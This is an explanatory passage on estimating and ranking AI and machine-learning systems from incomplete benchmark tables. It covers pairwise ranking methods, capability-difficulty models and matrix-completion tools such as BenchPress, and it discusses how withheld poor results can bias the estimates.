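1. On each task, rank the systems that have scores.
2. Consider every complete ranking that keeps this order, with the missing systems inserted at any position.
3. For each pair of systems, calculate the share of these rankings in which one is ahead of the other.
4. Add up the shares over all tasks and rank the systems by their totals, as in a Borda count.

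Listing all the rankings would take far too long for more than about ten systems, so the paper derives formulas for the shares. Every position is equally likely for a missing system, so its expected rank among $N$ systems is $(N+1)/2$, the middle of the table.

That assumption works well for DANN in the four-row example. DANN's true ranks on D→A and W→A are 3 and 2, and the assumption replaces both with 2.5, so its mean rank stays at 2.5 and the order of the four methods doesn't change. The assumption would work badly for STAR, which is last of thirty on both pairs. If those cells were blank, STAR would get a rank of 15.5 on each. A paper could therefore improve a weak method's position by leaving out its worst results.

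Himmi and colleagues tested the method on GLUE and three other collections of language tasks. They removed scores at random and compared each new ranking with the one from the full data. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 5% to 40% of the scores missing, their method's τ was more than 0.10 higher than that of a plain mean over the remaining tasks.

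The plain mean is easy to beat, since it has the same flaw that gave DANN an average of 93.7. The test compares each method's ranking with its own full-data ranking, so it measures stability. Because the scores were removed at random, the test doesn't show how well the method works when authors hide poor results.

The researchers also give a margin of error for the estimated chance that one system beats another:

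$$c=\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\delta}{2z}},$$

where $z$ is the number of comparisons and $\delta$ is the permitted error rate. With six tasks and a 5% error rate, the margin is 0.50. Even a method that won on all six would barely pass, and a single blank would make that impossible.

### Estimating ability and difficulty

Another approach predicts the missing scores from estimates of how good each model is and how hard each task is. A simple version can be tried on Office-31, where DANN scores 2.0 points above the average of the other 29 rows on the four visible pairs. Adding 2.0 to the other rows' averages on the two hidden pairs gives 72.8 for D→A and 73.9 for W→A, compared with true scores of 71.8 and 73.5. DANN's estimated six-pair average is then 86.9, which is only 0.2 points too high but moves it from eighth place to sixth.

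Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a version that can join benchmarks of very different difficulty. They model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\bigl(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 3, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 23% and GPT-5 (2.65) would score 88%.

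Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common. If one was tested on an easy benchmark and the other on a hard one, models with scores on both link the two scales. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places the other models relative to them.

Ho and colleagues fitted the statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible cells. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The average $R^2$, the share of variation in scores that the statistical model explained, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These figures appear to describe the scores used for fitting, so they don't measure how well the statistical model predicts scores it wasn't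 fitted to.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test with images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If a developer withheld results from its models' weakest area, the formula would fill in scores that are too high. The estimates also depend on how the benchmarks are divided, because splitting one into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight.

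### How well completion recovers hidden scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether missing scores can be recovered. Their method, BenchPress, first stretches percentage scores near 0 and 100, where models bunch together. It then fits an overall level, an offset for each model, an offset for each benchmark and a correction based on two hidden factors. They used two factors because two worked better than any other number. One roughly tracks general capability, and the other separates areas such as coding and competition mathematics.

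They hid half of each model's known scores at random. The median error of the predictions was 4.6 points, so half of them were further off than that. They also checked whether the completed tables put pairs of models in the right order on each benchmark:

| True gap between the two models | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Any | 83.8% |
| At least 1 point | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% |
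| At least 5 points | 92.1% |

Predictions this accurate can help a developer decide whether a test is worth running, but they can't support a claim that one model beats another by a point or two. In some of these pairs, one of the two scores was measured rather than predicted, which makes the order easier to predict correctly.

Another test predicted the scores of 27 models, using only models released earlier and some of each model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points with five of a model's scores revealed and 2.57 with ten. But the researchers counted the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Each model had more than 20 scores, so with ten revealed, nearly half of the errors could be zero by definition. The 4.6-point figure covers only hidden scores, so it is a better guide to the error on missing entries.

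GPT-5.5 predicted the same hidden scores more accurately when given the names of the models and benchmarks, with a median error of 3.5 points instead of 4.7. It may have memorized some published results.

Newer methods may reduce these errors. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tested a network called MatrixFormer on the BenchPress data. With up to 15 scores visible per model, MatrixFormer had 23% lower error than kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Kernel ridge regression itself did little better than guessing each task's average. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses models' answers to individual questions, which methods based on total scores discard.

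All these tests hide published scores and check how well a method predicts them. The MatrixFormer paper notes that naturally missing entries have no true value to check against. If developers withhold poor results, the published scores are higher than the missing ones would be. A method can then predict hidden published scores well but still overestimate the missing ones. A reader who suspects this can use the bounds, which don't depend on why a cell is blank, or ask someone to run the missing test.
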